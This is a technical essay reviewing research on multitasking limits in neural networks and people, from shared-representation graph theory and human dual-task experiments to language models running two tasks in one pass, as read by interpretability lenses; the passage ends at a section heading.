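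The network could also learn the third task with a separate set of colour units. Those units would stay off while it named the colour, so the colour would not affect the key press, and the network could again name the colour and press the key for the word at the same time. But separate units make the network larger. With two colours and two words, a network that shares units needs four hidden units for all four possible tasks, while one with separate units for each task needs eight.

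To find out how many tasks a network can run at once, Musslick and colleagues draw a dependency graph. Each task is a point, and a line joins any two tasks that clash in either way. The network's multitasking capability is the size of the largest independent set, meaning the largest group of points with no lines between them. The three tasks with shared colour units form a triangle, so the largest independent set has one member. Without the third task, no line joins the other two, so the capability is two.

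A slightly bigger network shows why this number can mislead. The stimulus now varies in colour, word and location, and the network can speak, press a key or press a pedal. It has learned to respond to colour by speech or key, to the word by key or pedal, and to location by pedal or speech. These six tasks make 15 pairs. Six pairs share an input or an output, another six interfere through a third task, and three can run together, such as naming the colour while pressing the pedal for the word. The capability is therefore two. But if the network has to name the colour, press the key for the word and press the pedal for the location, it can do only one of these at a time, even though no two of them share an input or an output.

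### Overlap, size and depth

Musslick and colleagues calculated the capability of every possible network that had five to eight stimulus dimensions (such as colour or word), as many kinds of response, and the same number of learned responses for each stimulus dimension. On average, capability fell steeply as the number of responses per dimension rose. The number of possible networks grows quickly, to more than 2.25 trillion with eight stimulus dimensions and four responses each, so for networks of up to 50 dimensions they studied only those in which the tasks are spread evenly over the responses.

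Even spreading turns out to be the worst case. They measured it with entropy, where pᵢ is the share of tasks that use response i:

evenness = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Eight tasks divided equally among four responses have an evenness of 2 bits. If four tasks use one response, two use another and one uses each of the remaining two, the evenness is 1.75 bits. Capability is higher when sharing is concentrated on a few responses, because fewer tasks then share the others.

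Despite these counts, sharing need not reduce capability. In *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Multitasking*, Alon, Cohen and colleagues (2017) describe networks in which each of n inputs has very many learned responses, yet n/2 tasks can run together. They therefore ask instead what fraction of any group of tasks that share no inputs or outputs can run at once. For the three tasks with speech, key and pedal, the fraction is one third.

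Their main theorem covers networks with n inputs and n outputs in which every input has learned exactly d outputs, and every output serves exactly d inputs. It assumes that two tasks always clash if a third task links them. In any such network there is a group of n tasks, using every input and every output once, of which at most this many can run together:

9n / √d

The theorem's limit on the share, 9/√d, shrinks towards zero as d grows, however the network is wired. The limit is 30% when d is 900 and 10% when d is 8,100, but it restricts nothing until d passes 81, because below that 9/√d is more than 1. Musslick and colleagues cite estimates that each area of the macaque cortex connects with 20 to 40 others, and they regard this as enough overlap to keep capability very low. They may be right, but their evidence is the counts and simulations, since the theorem sets no limit when d is that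 small.

Alon and colleagues also prove results for other kinds of network. Leaving out constant factors, the shares are:

| Network | Group of tasks | Share that can run together |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, equal overlap d | Worst group of n tasks | At most 1/√d |
| r layers, equal overlap d | Worst group of n tasks | At most r/d^(1−1/r) |
| Two layers, unequal overlap with average d | Worst group of any size | At most (log n / d)^(1/3) |
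| Two layers, specially built | Any group of up to about log n / log d tasks | 1/2 |

In the row for deeper networks, a task is a path from the input layer to the output layer, and two paths clash if they touch or if a single connection joins them. More layers give signals more places to cross. With d at 10,000, the formula gives an upper limit on capacity of 2% for two layers, 0.65% for three and 0.4% for four. When Alon and colleagues wrote, it was an open problem whether the true capacity keeps falling with every added layer.

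The result in the last row allows two tasks to run together only in groups of at least three, because half of a group of two is one task. This limits multitasking even for people who don't want to do all n tasks at once.

### Would a bigger network help?

Musslick and colleagues conclude that sharing representations restricts multitasking almost regardless of the network's size. If so, that would explain why a brain with billions of neurons can do so few tasks at once. Earlier simulations that they summarise also suggest this. When each pathway overlapped with a fifth of the others and overlapping pathways conflicted 75% of the time, the best number of tasks to run at once levelled off between 10 and 30, well above people's limit, even in networks with 1,000 pathways.

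A result by Alon and colleagues limits this conclusion. In a two-layer network with equal overlap, at least 1/(2d) of any group of tasks that share no inputs or outputs can run together. If d is 5, a network with 100 inputs can run at least 10 tasks together, and one with 1,000 inputs can run at least 100. So capacity must grow with network size if d stays fixed. If each input links to a fifth of all outputs, d grows with the network, and the guaranteed minimum is 2.5 tasks at every size.

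So whether more neurons would help depends on whether overlap grows in proportion to the number of skills. Researchers cannot yet determine this from brain imaging, because it is too coarse to count the representations two tasks share.

Petri, Musslick and colleagues (2017), in *Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures*, agree that the maximum number of parallel tasks grows in step with network size. They argue that the maximum matters less than the number a network can expect to run when circumstances choose the tasks. This is an average over all groups of a given size:

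expected number = Σ β × (probability that exactly β of the tasks can run together)

For a random pair from the six tasks above, the network can run both with probability 3/15 and only one with probability 12/15, so the expected number of tasks it can run is 1.2, against a maximum of 2. Using an approximation for larger networks, Petri and colleagues found that this expected number grows far more slowly than the network.

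Part of that result is arithmetic. A group of five tasks can never have more than five running at once, so that number must fall as a share of a growing network even if no tasks clash. And if each task clashes with a fixed number of others, two random tasks are less likely to clash in a bigger network. In the six-task network, each task clashes with four of the other five. In ten separate copies of that network, each task clashes with four of the other 59, so two random tasks can run together 93% of the time. The theory can explain why people struggle with just two tasks at once only if the overlap is much denser than that, at least among demanding tasks such as planning and talking.

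Petri and colleagues trained 480 networks on 4 to 30 tasks each, and the size of the largest independent set almost perfectly matched the number of tasks each network could run at once with 90% accuracy. They had fixed some of the weights so that tasks with the same input would share hidden units. The test therefore supports predicting a network's capacity from how its tasks share units, but it cannot show that networks would come to share units without those fixed weights.

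### Predicting clashes from tasks done alone

In their own simulations, Musslick and colleagues let networks learn their hidden representations freely. They trained 20 networks on ten tasks each, one task at a time. The tasks came from the 25 possible pairings of five stimulus dimensions with five kinds of response. For each task, they averaged the activity of every hidden and output unit. They treated two tasks as sharing a representation in a layer if their average patterns there had a correlation above 0.5. They used these patterns to draw the dependency graph and predict what would happen when the networks ran several tasks at once, which the networks had never done in training.

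Accuracy dropped at about the predicted number of tasks, although the graph overestimated the limit for networks with higher predicted capability. Among groups of the same size, accuracy was lower when the graph contained more clashes. The method could be useful in practice because it requires measuring each task only once, while 25 tasks allow more than 1,500 combinations. In principle, researchers could apply it to brain scans of people performing single tasks.

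Accuracy fell as the number of tasks rose even when no two tasks clashed on the graph, because the graph left out one source of interference. During single-task training, the networks had learned to suppress the responses that a task did not need, so the task unit for naming a colour also suppressed key presses. This interference does not come from shared hidden units, and a person who has only practised two skills separately might have the same problem.

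The graph also treats every clash as total, whereas a leak can be weak or strong. To study this, Musslick and colleagues trained networks on five tasks. In terms of the earlier example, these are:

- naming the colour
- pressing the key for the word
- pressing the pedal for the location
- pressing the key for the colour
- reading the word aloud

The last two tasks could cause interference between naming the colour and pressing the key for the word. Musslick and colleagues varied how much training these two received, from none to 150% of what the other tasks got. With more of this training, the networks were less accurate at naming the colour and pressing the key for the word at the same time. As little as 30% reduced accuracy. Naming the colour while pressing the pedal was almost unaffected, as expected from the graph.

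They also checked response times, with a test that psychologists use on people. Suppose a network working on one task at a time names the colour within half a second on 90% of trials and presses the key within half a second on 80%. If the tasks do not affect each other, it should finish both within half a second on at least 70% of trials (90 + 80 − 100) and at most 80%. All the pairs fell below the lower limit at some point, probably because of the learned suppression. The pair that combined naming the colour with pressing the key for the word fell furthest below it, when the two leaking tasks had had the most training.

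### Delays from lingering activity

None of this yet explains the psychological refractory period, in which people answer a letter more slowly the sooner it follows a tone. In that experiment the tasks need not run together, and a person could simply take them in turn. Musslick and colleagues suggest that taking turns has a cost because activity from one task lingers in units that the next one needs. They added this to the trained networks with one formula for the input to each hidden and output unit:

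carried input = (1 − p) × new input + p × previous carried input

The value p sets how long activity persists. When p is 0, activity vanishes as soon as its source stops. After five steps, which represent half a second, a signal of 1 falls to 0.33 if p is 0.8 and to 0.59 if p is 0.9.

The networks then did two tasks in sequence. In one version, the network pressed the key for the word and then named the colour. It had also learned to read words aloud, so lingering activity in the word units could leak into speech and slow the naming. In the other version, it pressed the pedal for the location before naming the colour, and there was no such leak. The task unit for the opening task came on at the start and went off once the network had responded. Musslick and colleagues switched on the task unit for naming at whatever moment gave the highest rate of reward:

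reward rate = (accuracy on the opening task × accuracy on naming) / (0.5 seconds + total time)

When any activity lingered, the networks named the colour more slowly as the gap got shorter, just as people respond more slowly to the letter. The delay was larger after the word task than after the location task, where the small remaining delay probably came from learned suppression. The gap did not affect the speed of the first task, which is also true of people in most experiments.

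The curves are similar in shape but not in timing. The simulated gaps ranged from 1 to 8 seconds, while those in Hirsch and colleagues' experiment were at most 2 seconds. Musslick and colleagues also built the first task's priority into the simulation, as experimenters do through their instructions to people, so that task's steady speed is not independent support.

In a simple queue, the letter waits only until the person has decided about the tone. But Welford in 1952 and Marill in 1957 reported delays longer than the response to the tone itself. A simple queue can't produce these delays, but a network whose activity fades slowly can. Other researchers have found delays shorter than a queue predicts, which the network can match with less persistence or less sharing. This flexibility is also a weakness, because almost any delay will fit unless researchers have a separate way to measure persistence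 and sharing.

The same mechanism made the networks slower whenever they switched tasks instead of repeating one. Switching generally slowed them most when both tasks used the same responses, as it does in people. The model also predicts that switching should be slower even between two tasks with different responses if a third task links them, which Musslick and colleagues had not seen anyone test.

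### A test with coloured words

Musslick and colleagues also tested the third-task idea on 21 people, who saw the words RED, GREEN, BLUE and BROWN in any of those four colours and in one of four places on a screen. They practised naming the ink colour, pressing a key for the word's position and pressing a key for the word itself. Then they named the colour while doing each of the key-press tasks. People who can read already have a strong pathway from words to speech. If they learn the word keys using the same representation of words, the word should interfere with what they say when they try to name the ink colour.

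Participants managed both responses on 76% of trials with the position keys when the word and ink matched, and on 72% when they did not. With the word keys, the figures were 28% and 11%, compared with the 6% expected from guessing. The paper's table has somewhat different numbers (86%, 81%, 33% and 10%), but the pattern is the same. Simulated networks had also done worse with the word keys, especially when word and ink conflicted.

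However, the word keys were harder even on their own. People took about 0.72 to 0.78 seconds to respond with them, against 0.5 for the position keys. Each stimulus stayed on the screen for only 0.85 seconds, so someone with a central bottleneck, who had to choose the two responses one after the other, would also run short of time with the word keys.

To allow for the difference in speed, Musslick and colleagues computed a capacity coefficient for every time t:

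C(t) = [log P(colour named by t) + log P(key pressed by t)] / log P(both done by t)

The two probabilities in the numerator come from the tasks done alone. If each is 0.8 and the tasks do not interfere, people should finish both by time t on 64% of trials, and C is 1. If they finish both on only 40%, C is 0.49. C stayed below 1 for both combinations, so even the supposedly independent tasks interfered. The prediction was that C would be lower with the word keys at all response times. It was lower for responses faster than 0.74 seconds and for slow ones, but about the same in between. Musslick and colleagues suggest that people with intermediate times may have been doing the tasks in turn. The experiment supports the idea of leakage through a third task, but does not exclude a bottleneck.

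Brain imaging gives some support too. Garner and Dux reported in 2015 that people who trained on two tasks together improved most when the brain activity for the two tasks became most distinct. They found this only in frontoparietal and subcortical regions, though, and a bottleneck theorist might well place a central mechanism there. Nijboer and colleagues found a more widespread pattern.

### What a bottleneck theorist could answer

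The simulations show that a delay like people's can arise without a central bottleneck, but they don't show that people have none. EPIC, an older computer model of human performance, has no central limit and gets its delays from competition over particular processors and from deliberate postponement. ACT-R/PM, another older model, has a central processor that handles one task at a time, and according to Musslick and colleagues, it accounts for the refractory period just as well.

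The networks pass activity from layer to layer continuously, while a bottleneck model divides the work into stages. Pashler also anticipated part of this challenge in 1994, when he wrote that his predictions did not need strictly separate stages, as long as a completed stage had no further influence on later ones. Lingering activity breaks that condition, so experiments could in principle distinguish the two accounts. Blurring the letter, as in the locus-of-slack method, seems a good place to start, because the simulations varied the gap and the persistence but not how hard the second stimulus was to recognise.

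People's responses to the first of two tasks can also depend on the second. In a 1998 experiment by Hommel, people pressed a left or right key for a letter's colour and then said "left" or "right" to identify the letter. They pressed the key more slowly when the word they were about to say conflicted with it. This slowing is hard to explain with a strict queue, but is expected if pressing left and saying "left" share a representation. The networks in these simulations have no such shared representation, and nobody had built and tested an extension that included one when Musslick and colleagues wrote.

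The tasks in all this work are also simple, each mapping a single feature to a single response, whereas planning a meal or holding a conversation involves many steps that depend on one another. Some tasks even help each other, as when a musician sings and plays the same song. Depth and repeated steps would create more places for the paths of different tasks to cross, but they would also give a network more ways to schedule its work, which the graph cannot capture because it does not represent time.

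The most serious difficulty may be that the simulations give every task its own separate task unit, so by design control cannot run short. If a brain's goals share representations, as colours and words do, holding two goals at once could cause interference before either task begins. Musslick and colleagues accept that this is possible. The limit would still be caused by sharing, but for a person trying to do two things at once it would be hard to distinguish from a central bottleneck.

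## Can a network learn to run tasks in parallel, and what does it give up?

The network that pressed the wrong key for GREEN in red ink could have avoided the mistake with a second set of colour units used only for key presses. Any network with enough units can learn that arrangement, but it learns more slowly than a network that shares units between tasks, because shared units learn from the examples of every task they serve.

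Sharing representations also helps a learner generalise. *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control* (Musslick and Cohen, 2021) gives the example of birds. Nobody sees a bird fly and lay an egg at the same moment, so to learn that birds typically do both, a person needs one representation of a bird that each experience can change. Multi-task learning, which has improved computer vision and speech recognition, relies on the same effect.

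### The price of parallel work

Musslick, Saxe and colleagues (2017), in *Multitasking Capability Versus Learning Efficiency in Neural Network Architectures*, calculated the loss of learning speed. They used a network simple enough that they could solve the equations for its learning exactly. Its units only add up their inputs, and the designer sets switches that turn off every group of units the current task does not need. The network has M kinds of input and M kinds of response, and every pairing of the two is a task.

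If all tasks with the same input share hidden units, M tasks train the same connections, and the network learns √M times as fast as it would learn one task alone. But it can run only one task at a time. To run more, the designer divides the responses into Q groups and gives each group its own hidden units. One task from each group can then run in the same pass, but only M/Q tasks train each set of units. The number of training steps, t, follows the rule:

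t² ∝ Q / M

With four kinds of input and four kinds of response, there are 16 tasks, and the rule gives:

| Tasks that can run together | Tasks that train each set of hidden units | Training time compared with full sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.4 times |
| 4 | 1 | 2 times |

Training time grows only with the square root of the number of parallel tasks. A network that ran 100 tasks together would need ten times as much training as one with full sharing, and 100 times as many hidden units. That seems a fairly good trade-off if the tasks must be done together. But the rule holds for a very simple network and assumes that someone has already set the switches correctly.

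### What makes a network share

An ordinary network has no designer to set its switches, so it learns for itself which units each task uses. Musslick, Saxe and colleagues trained such networks on nine tasks, one at a time. Each task turned five numbers into a choice among five responses. In some sets of tasks, those that used different kinds of response read the same five numbers, and in others they read partly or wholly different ones. After training, the researchers switched on two tasks together and scored each one by the activity of its five response units:

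accuracy = activity of the correct unit / total activity of the five units

Accuracy is the correct unit's share of the total activity. If that unit has an activity of 0.6 and the other four have 0.1 each, accuracy is 60%. If all five are equally active, it is 20%. The more input the tasks shared, the more similar their learned representations became, and the worse the networks performed two tasks at once. When Musslick and colleagues repeated the simulation in *On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control*, networks also learned faster when the tasks shared more input, especially when the overlap was nearly complete.

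These results do not show that sharing was the cause, because the tasks differed from one set to the next. Musslick, Saxe and colleagues therefore kept the tasks the same and changed only the starting weights, so that some networks began with similar representations for related tasks and others with distinct ones. When tasks used exactly the same input, networks that started out sharing learned faster and multitasked worse. The differences were modest, with training taking between 70 and 85 rounds and multitasking accuracy staying below 55% whatever the starting weights. Starting with distinct representations was not enough to make a network multitask well while it still practised one task at a time. When tasks had no input in common, sharing brought little or no gain in learning speed but still harmed multitasking.

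### Training on several tasks at once

Practising tasks together can train a network to separate them. If the network whose colour units leak into the keys practises only one task at a time, the leak never causes an error, so training doesn't correct it. If it practises naming the ink colour and pressing the key for the word at the same time, the word GREEN in red ink produces an error, and training changes the weights that caused it. Practising both tasks on RED in red ink achieves much less, because the leaked colour signal favours the correct key.

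Musslick and colleagues tested this with nine tasks, which combined three kinds of input with three kinds of response. They trained nine copies of each of 100 networks. One copy practised only single tasks. The other eight did three tasks at once on 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their training examples. For each of these copies, the inputs in the three-task examples either always agreed, like the word RED in red ink, or always conflicted. They then measured how similar the hidden patterns were for tasks that used the same input.

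| Training | Average correlation between tasks with the same input |
|---|---|
| Single tasks only | 0.77 |
| Some multitasking, inputs agree | 0.66 to 0.74 |
| Some multitasking, inputs conflict | 0.34 to 0.42 |

Conflicting examples separated the tasks far more than agreeing ones did. Even when conflicting examples made up only a fifth of training, the correlation fell to about 0.4, and raising their share further lowered it only slightly. Networks that practised more multitasking got better at it but took longer to master the single tasks. Both effects were stronger with conflicting examples.

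### A drone with four tasks

Those networks had one hidden layer and artificial tasks. Ravi and colleagues looked for the same trade-off in a deeper network that controlled a simulated drone over an ocean with whales, dolphins, orcas and boats. The drone received GPS coordinates and a camera image, and it had two outputs, a position in the image and a type of object:

| Input | Output: position in the image | Output: type of object |
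|---|---|---|
| GPS coordinates | Mark where the coordinates fall | Say what is likely to be there |
| Camera image | Mark where the object is | Name the object |

It could do at most two of these in one pass, for example marking where the coordinates fell while naming the object in the picture. The image went through a convolutional network, a design that looks for the same small patterns all over a picture, and the coordinates went through a single layer. A task signal multiplied the activity of each hidden unit by a number between 0 and 1:

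gate = 1 / (1 + e^−(task signal − β))

The constant β keeps units nearly off unless a task turns them on. If β is 3, a unit passes on about 5% of its activity when it gets no task signal and about 95% when the signal is 6. Two tasks share a unit if both open its gate.

In one experiment, Ravi and colleagues fixed the gates so that tasks shared anything from none to all of the hidden units. More sharing made learning faster and multitasking worse, as in the small networks. Even the networks with no shared hidden units made some multitasking errors, so single-task practice had left another source of interference. In a second experiment, the networks learned their own gates, starting from heavy sharing, and spent 0% to 90% of their training on multitasking. More multitasking practice slowed learning and made the tasks' representations less alike, mostly in the later layers, which are closest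 to the outputs where the tasks interfere.

Ravi and colleagues then asked whether a program could decide for itself which kind of practice to choose. On each of 5,000 trials the drone had to do all four tasks, either one at a time or in pairs. Working one at a time reduced the reward by an unknown cost c:

reward for one task at a time = accuracy / (1 + c)

If c is 0.5 and the network is 90% accurate on single tasks, single-tasking earns a reward of 0.6, so multitasking earns a higher reward on that trial once its accuracy passes 60%. Single-task practice might still be worthwhile early on because it improves accuracy sooner.

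The program estimated how the reward for each strategy would grow with practice, and how uncertain that estimate was. Before each choice, it used Thompson sampling: it drew one plausible learning curve for each strategy, added up the rewards the curve predicted for the remaining trials, and picked the strategy with the larger total. The curves varied widely at first, so the program tried both strategies, then settled on one as evidence built up. Over 15 runs it earned almost as much as the better of the two fixed strategies, except where they were nearly tied and it needed longer to tell them apart. It chose single tasks less often as the cost c rose, and more often when the inputs were noisy.

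This was a small test, with only four tasks and at most two running at once. Ravi and colleagues also mention a way to avoid interference that is not available to people, which is to run a separate copy of the trained network for each task. This takes more memory and computation.

Later work by the same researchers has mostly been theoretical. *Topological limits to the parallel processing capability of network architectures* (2021) is the journal version of Petri and colleagues' work on task graphs. Musslick and Cohen applied the trade-off to vision. If a person sees a red car and a grey house, and the same neurons represent the colour of both, she cannot tell from those neurons alone which object is red. She can attend to one object at a time, or learn a dedicated representation for a familiar combination, as people seem to do for faces they know. Other researchers have built language models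 that handle several streams of text in parallel.

### Fast learning now or parallel work later

Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency of learning vs. processing*, worked out when it is worth learning to multitask. They simulated an ideal Bayesian agent, which updates its estimates by the rules of probability and chooses the option with the highest expected reward. On each of 1,000 trials, the agent received between one and four tasks. It could use shared representations and do the tasks in turn, or use separate ones and do them all at once. Each correct answer earned 1 point, but when the agent did the tasks in turn, it lost C points on the second task, 2C on the third and 3C on the fourth as a penalty for the delay.

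With perfect accuracy, three tasks earn 3 points if done together and 1 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.8 points if done in turn with C at 0.4. But 70% of trials had only one task, which earns the same reward either way, and trials with two, three or four tasks made up 10% each. The average reward per trial was therefore 1.6 points for doing tasks in parallel and 1.6 − C for doing them in turn.

The agent also had to learn each strategy, and Sagiv and colleagues gave each one an S-shaped learning curve that depended on how often the agent had used it. The shared strategy reached 50% accuracy after 200 trials, and the separate one took up to three times as long. Suppose the separate strategy took twice as long, or 400 trials, which is also what the square-root rule gives for four kinds of input and four kinds of response. The curves are steep enough to treat as a switch from failure to success, so an agent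 that uses only the shared strategy would earn points on about 800 trials, and one that uses only the separate strategy would earn them on about 600.

| Penalty C | Total with shared representations | Total with separate representations | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 800 × 1.4 = 1,120 | 600 × 1.6 = 960 | Shared |
| 0.4 | 800 × 1.2 = 960 | 600 × 1.6 = 960 | Tie |
| 0.6 | 800 × 1.0 = 800 | 600 × 1.6 = 960 | Separate |

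The agent switches to separate representations at a penalty of 0.4 points. Over 5,000 trials, it switches at only about 0.07 points. A longer future gives it more time to make up for what it loses while learning separate representations.

Discounting later rewards has the opposite effect. Sagiv and colleagues made a point on trial t worth γ^(0.025t), where γ is the discount factor. (They print the exponent with a minus sign, which would make later points worth more, but their results fit the positive exponent.) With γ at 0.9, the choice switches at about 0.75 instead of 0.4. They call this weak discounting, but it makes a point on the last trial worth only 7% of one on the first.

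In simulations by Sagiv and colleagues, the agent did not know the learning curves and had to estimate them from its successes and failures. It still chose to do the tasks one at a time on most trials over a broad range of settings. Some of that breadth comes from including settings that heavily discount later points, down to a γ of 0.5, where a point on trial 400 is worth about a thousandth of one on the first. Sagiv and colleagues conclude that people's trouble with multitasking may come from having limited time to learn rather than from a flaw in the brain. This is plausible for skills that people use briefly or rarely do together, but weaker for skills such as driving and talking, which many people combine for decades. Practising one strategy also did not improve the agent's performance in the other, whereas people can learn tasks separately and combine them later.

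### What practice does for people

Beginning pianists pick out a melody one finger at a time, and with practice they learn to play chords. In the network account, practice separates the representations that these movements once shared. A bottleneck theorist could answer that the experienced pianist still chooses one response at a time, only much faster.

In 2001, Schumacher and colleagues reported that some people reached "virtually perfect time sharing" after dual-task training, meaning that adding a second task barely affected their performance. Others did not, and the researchers left open whether they would have reached it with more practice.

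A bottleneck can remain even when the dual-task cost is zero. Suppose practice cuts the time a person needs to choose a response from 150 milliseconds to 30, and she takes 70 milliseconds to recognise a tone and 100 to recognise a letter. If they appear together, she chooses her response to the tone between 70 and 100 milliseconds, finishing just as she recognises the letter. She answers both as fast as she would answer either alone, although she still makes one decision at a time.

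Comparing different kinds of practice offers better evidence. In a 2011 experiment described by Musslick and colleagues, Liepelt and colleagues trained two groups for seven sessions. One group practised two tasks separately, and the other practised them both separately and together. The mixed group multitasked better in an eighth session. If practice only sped up each decision, separate practice should have worked about as well. The networks showed a similar advantage for mixed training, but people might instead have learned to coordinate the two tasks better without separating their representations. Other researchers have argued that single-task practice can be enough.

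Testing whether the benefit of practice transfers to new tasks could help decide between these explanations, because better coordination should help with any pair of tasks, while separated representations should help only with the tasks people practised. Musslick and colleagues cite studies that found little or no transfer. Musslick and Cohen, however, cite transfer to related tasks as evidence against a different theory, that practice combines two tasks into a single "super-task". Both findings can be right if the benefit spreads only to similar tasks.

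Brain imaging gives some support to each side. Several studies found that practice reduced activity in prefrontal areas involved in control and increased it elsewhere. This could mean that practiced tasks bypass a central bottleneck, or that they interfere less and need less control. Other researchers think practice makes the same regions work more efficiently, which would have to happen if the bottleneck remained but became faster.

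The most direct evidence that practice separates the representations of tasks comes from Garner and Dux, who linked improvement to more distinct brain activity. Their trained group also developed more distinct patterns than a control group who practised visual search. But the trained group practised the tasks both singly and together, so the study does not establish which kind of practice separated the patterns. Decisions may also have become faster, and the link between separation and improvement does not rule this out. Practice probably separates the representations of some tasks, but nobody has shown that this explains near-perfect time sharing.

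Musslick and colleagues predicted that extensive practice would let people name a word's ink colour and press the key for the word at the same time, but their participants did only one block of 64 trials on that combination. A sharper test would give participants weeks of practice. A faster bottleneck should shorten their response times, while separate representations should also stop the word GREEN from interfering when someone says "red".

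## Can a language model carry two tasks in the same pass?

The small networks in the previous section had separate output units for each kind of response, so researchers could switch on two tasks and score both. A language model has only one output, the next token. It could still work on two tasks in a single pass if both affected the probabilities of that token, or if one ran in the middle layers and never reached the output.

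### Several answers competing for one token

Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, reported the first possibility and called it task superposition. They used in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Each prompt mixed 20 examples of each of several tasks in random order. In one prompt, some examples gave the sum of two numbers in digits, and others gave it in English, French or Spanish words. The prompt ended with "91 + 83 →". Llama-3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of 0.52, 0.22, 0.13 and 0.11, leaving about 0.02 for everything else.

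Xiong and colleagues describe the effect with a formula that they admit is a simplification:

P(output | prompt) ≈ Σ P(output | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

The sum runs over all the tasks the prompt might specify. Suppose half the examples match countries with their capitals, half match them with their continents, and the prompt ends with "France". If the model gives each task a probability of 0.5 and would answer either one correctly with probability 0.98, "Paris" and "Europe" get 0.49 each.

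In practice, the probabilities are less even. Although every task had the same number of examples, Llama-3 70B favoured sums written in digits, and Qwen-1.5 72B favoured sums written in English words. When the tasks were to give the first or last letter of a word, every model tested gave the last-letter answers almost no probability.

To test whether a model needs training on prompts that mix tasks, Xiong and colleagues trained a small model from scratch, with about 86 million weights. It learned to copy one character from a string of eight, such as the second or the sixth, and each training prompt contained examples of only one task. They then tested it on prompts that mixed two tasks. When half the examples copied the second character and half copied the sixth, the model gave each correct character a probability of roughly 0.5, and changing the mixture changed the probabilities to match.

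This model had an easier job than the networks of Musslick and colleagues, which did badly on pairs of tasks they had practised only one at a time. Those networks had to get two responses right at once, while this model only had to divide its probability between two answers. A well-calibrated model should also split its probability evenly when the prompt does not make clear which task to do. Still, the pass had to find both characters, so two computations did run together. They were unlikely to interfere, because both used the same string. The sums in French and English overlap even more, since both need the same total.

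A spread of probability over two answers does not complete two tasks, either. The program running the model picks only one token, and that choice changes the probabilities of the tasks. Suppose it picks the first token of "Europe", which has a probability of 0.98 under the continent task and 0.01 under the capital task. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the continent task rises from 0.5 to:

0.98 × 0.5 / (0.98 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) = 0.99

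The capital task now has almost no influence on the rest of the answer. Xiong and colleagues call this generation collapse and suggest superposed decoding as a possible way around it. This method feeds the model blended tokens to generate several continuations from one pass.

### Separate heads or blended tasks

Xiong and colleagues also proved that a transformer with seven layers and K attention heads per layer can perform K tasks in superposition. The proof describes a network that works in four steps:

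1. Different heads carry out the different tasks on every example in the prompt.
2. The network compares each result with the answer given in the example. A difference near zero identifies the task.
3. It averages these matches over all the examples.
4. It carries out every task on the final question and weights each answer by that task's average.

For instance, if three examples add 2 and one adds 6, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If the final question is 30, the network gives 32 a probability of 0.75 and 36 a probability of 0.25.

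This design removes interference by giving each task its own heads, just as a small network can give each task its own hidden units, so the number of heads has to grow with the number of tasks. The theorem doesn't show that training would find such weights.

Experiments on Llama-3 8B suggest a more blended arrangement. Xiong and colleagues extracted task vectors, which are patterns of activation that encode the task shown in a prompt. When a prompt mixed two tasks, its vector lay roughly on the line between the vectors for the separate tasks. They then inserted a blend of their own:

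blend = λ × (vector for task 1) + (1 − λ) × (vector for task 2)

The model again spread its probability over the answers to both tasks, but it gave more to irrelevant outputs than it did with mixed examples. Blending is therefore enough to produce superposition but does not fully explain it.

Xiong and colleagues mixed six tasks on two-digit numbers, such as doubling and squaring, and counted how many of the correct answers were among a model's six most likely outputs. The count generally rose with size in Qwen-1.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion weights. But an answer can rank in the top six even if its probability is very small, so the count is weak evidence of how well a model could complete each task.

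### Writing one thing while holding another

A model might instead keep the second task out of its output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tested this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They told the model to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits or working out 3² − 2.

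To detect the second task, they had to read the model's activations. Each position in a transformer has a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, translates this list into words. It measures how small changes to the list at one layer affect the list at the final layer, both at that position and at later ones:

J = average of ∂(final list) / ∂(list at this layer)

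Averaging over a thousand texts removes effects specific to one context. Gurnee and colleagues multiply the activations by J and apply the model's usual output step to get a ranking of the words that these activations tend to make the model produce, immediately or later.

When the model had copied as far as "ook" in "crookedly", the J-lens ranked "orange" first across a range of layers. In the arithmetic version, the top word changed from "arithmetic" in earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven" in later ones. In the last few layers, it was "edly", the next piece of text to copy. So the model did the arithmetic and continued the sentence in the same pass.

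Without an instruction, the target almost never ranked first, but it did on a substantial fraction of trials when the model was told to concentrate on it. Just naming the target somewhere in the prompt worked on most trials, and telling the model to focus added only a little, so much of the effect may be priming rather than anything like deliberate concentration. Telling the model not to think about the target left the target about as prominent as naming it did, which Gurnee and colleagues compare to people's difficulty in suppressing a thought.

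A harder silent task gave less reliable results. When the models had to count the characters in each line of a passage, the top-ranked number was correct 14% to 56% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, depending on the wording of the instruction.

*iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of test on open models. A model writes an unrelated sentence while computing 3² − 2, and the researchers look for "nine", "seven" and words such as "subtraction" in its activations. Their method runs the activations at one position through the model's remaining layers while blocking attention to every other position, so any concept that emerges must come from those activations. They compared it with the J-lens and with Patchscopes, which inserts the activations into a different prompt and lets the model continue.

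| Model | iLens | J-lens | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11.7% | 6.8% | 27.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 16.1% | 10.6% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18.2% | 15.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemma3-12B | 30.4% | 17.7% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.6% | 26.9% | 24.3% |

Each percentage is the share of layers at which a target word was among the ten most likely, averaged over 50 test items, rather than a share of trials. If "seven" was among the ten most likely words at 10 of 40 layers on every trial, the score would be about 25%, even though the model represented it every time.

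The Patchscopes scores may also partly reflect its own prompt. On another arithmetic test, it scored almost the same on three Qwen models of quite different sizes (62.0%, 62.0% and 61.9%). More importantly, the table compares ways of reading activations. It does not compare doing the sum alone with doing it while writing, so it can't show a dual-task cost.

### Why copying leaves room for a sum

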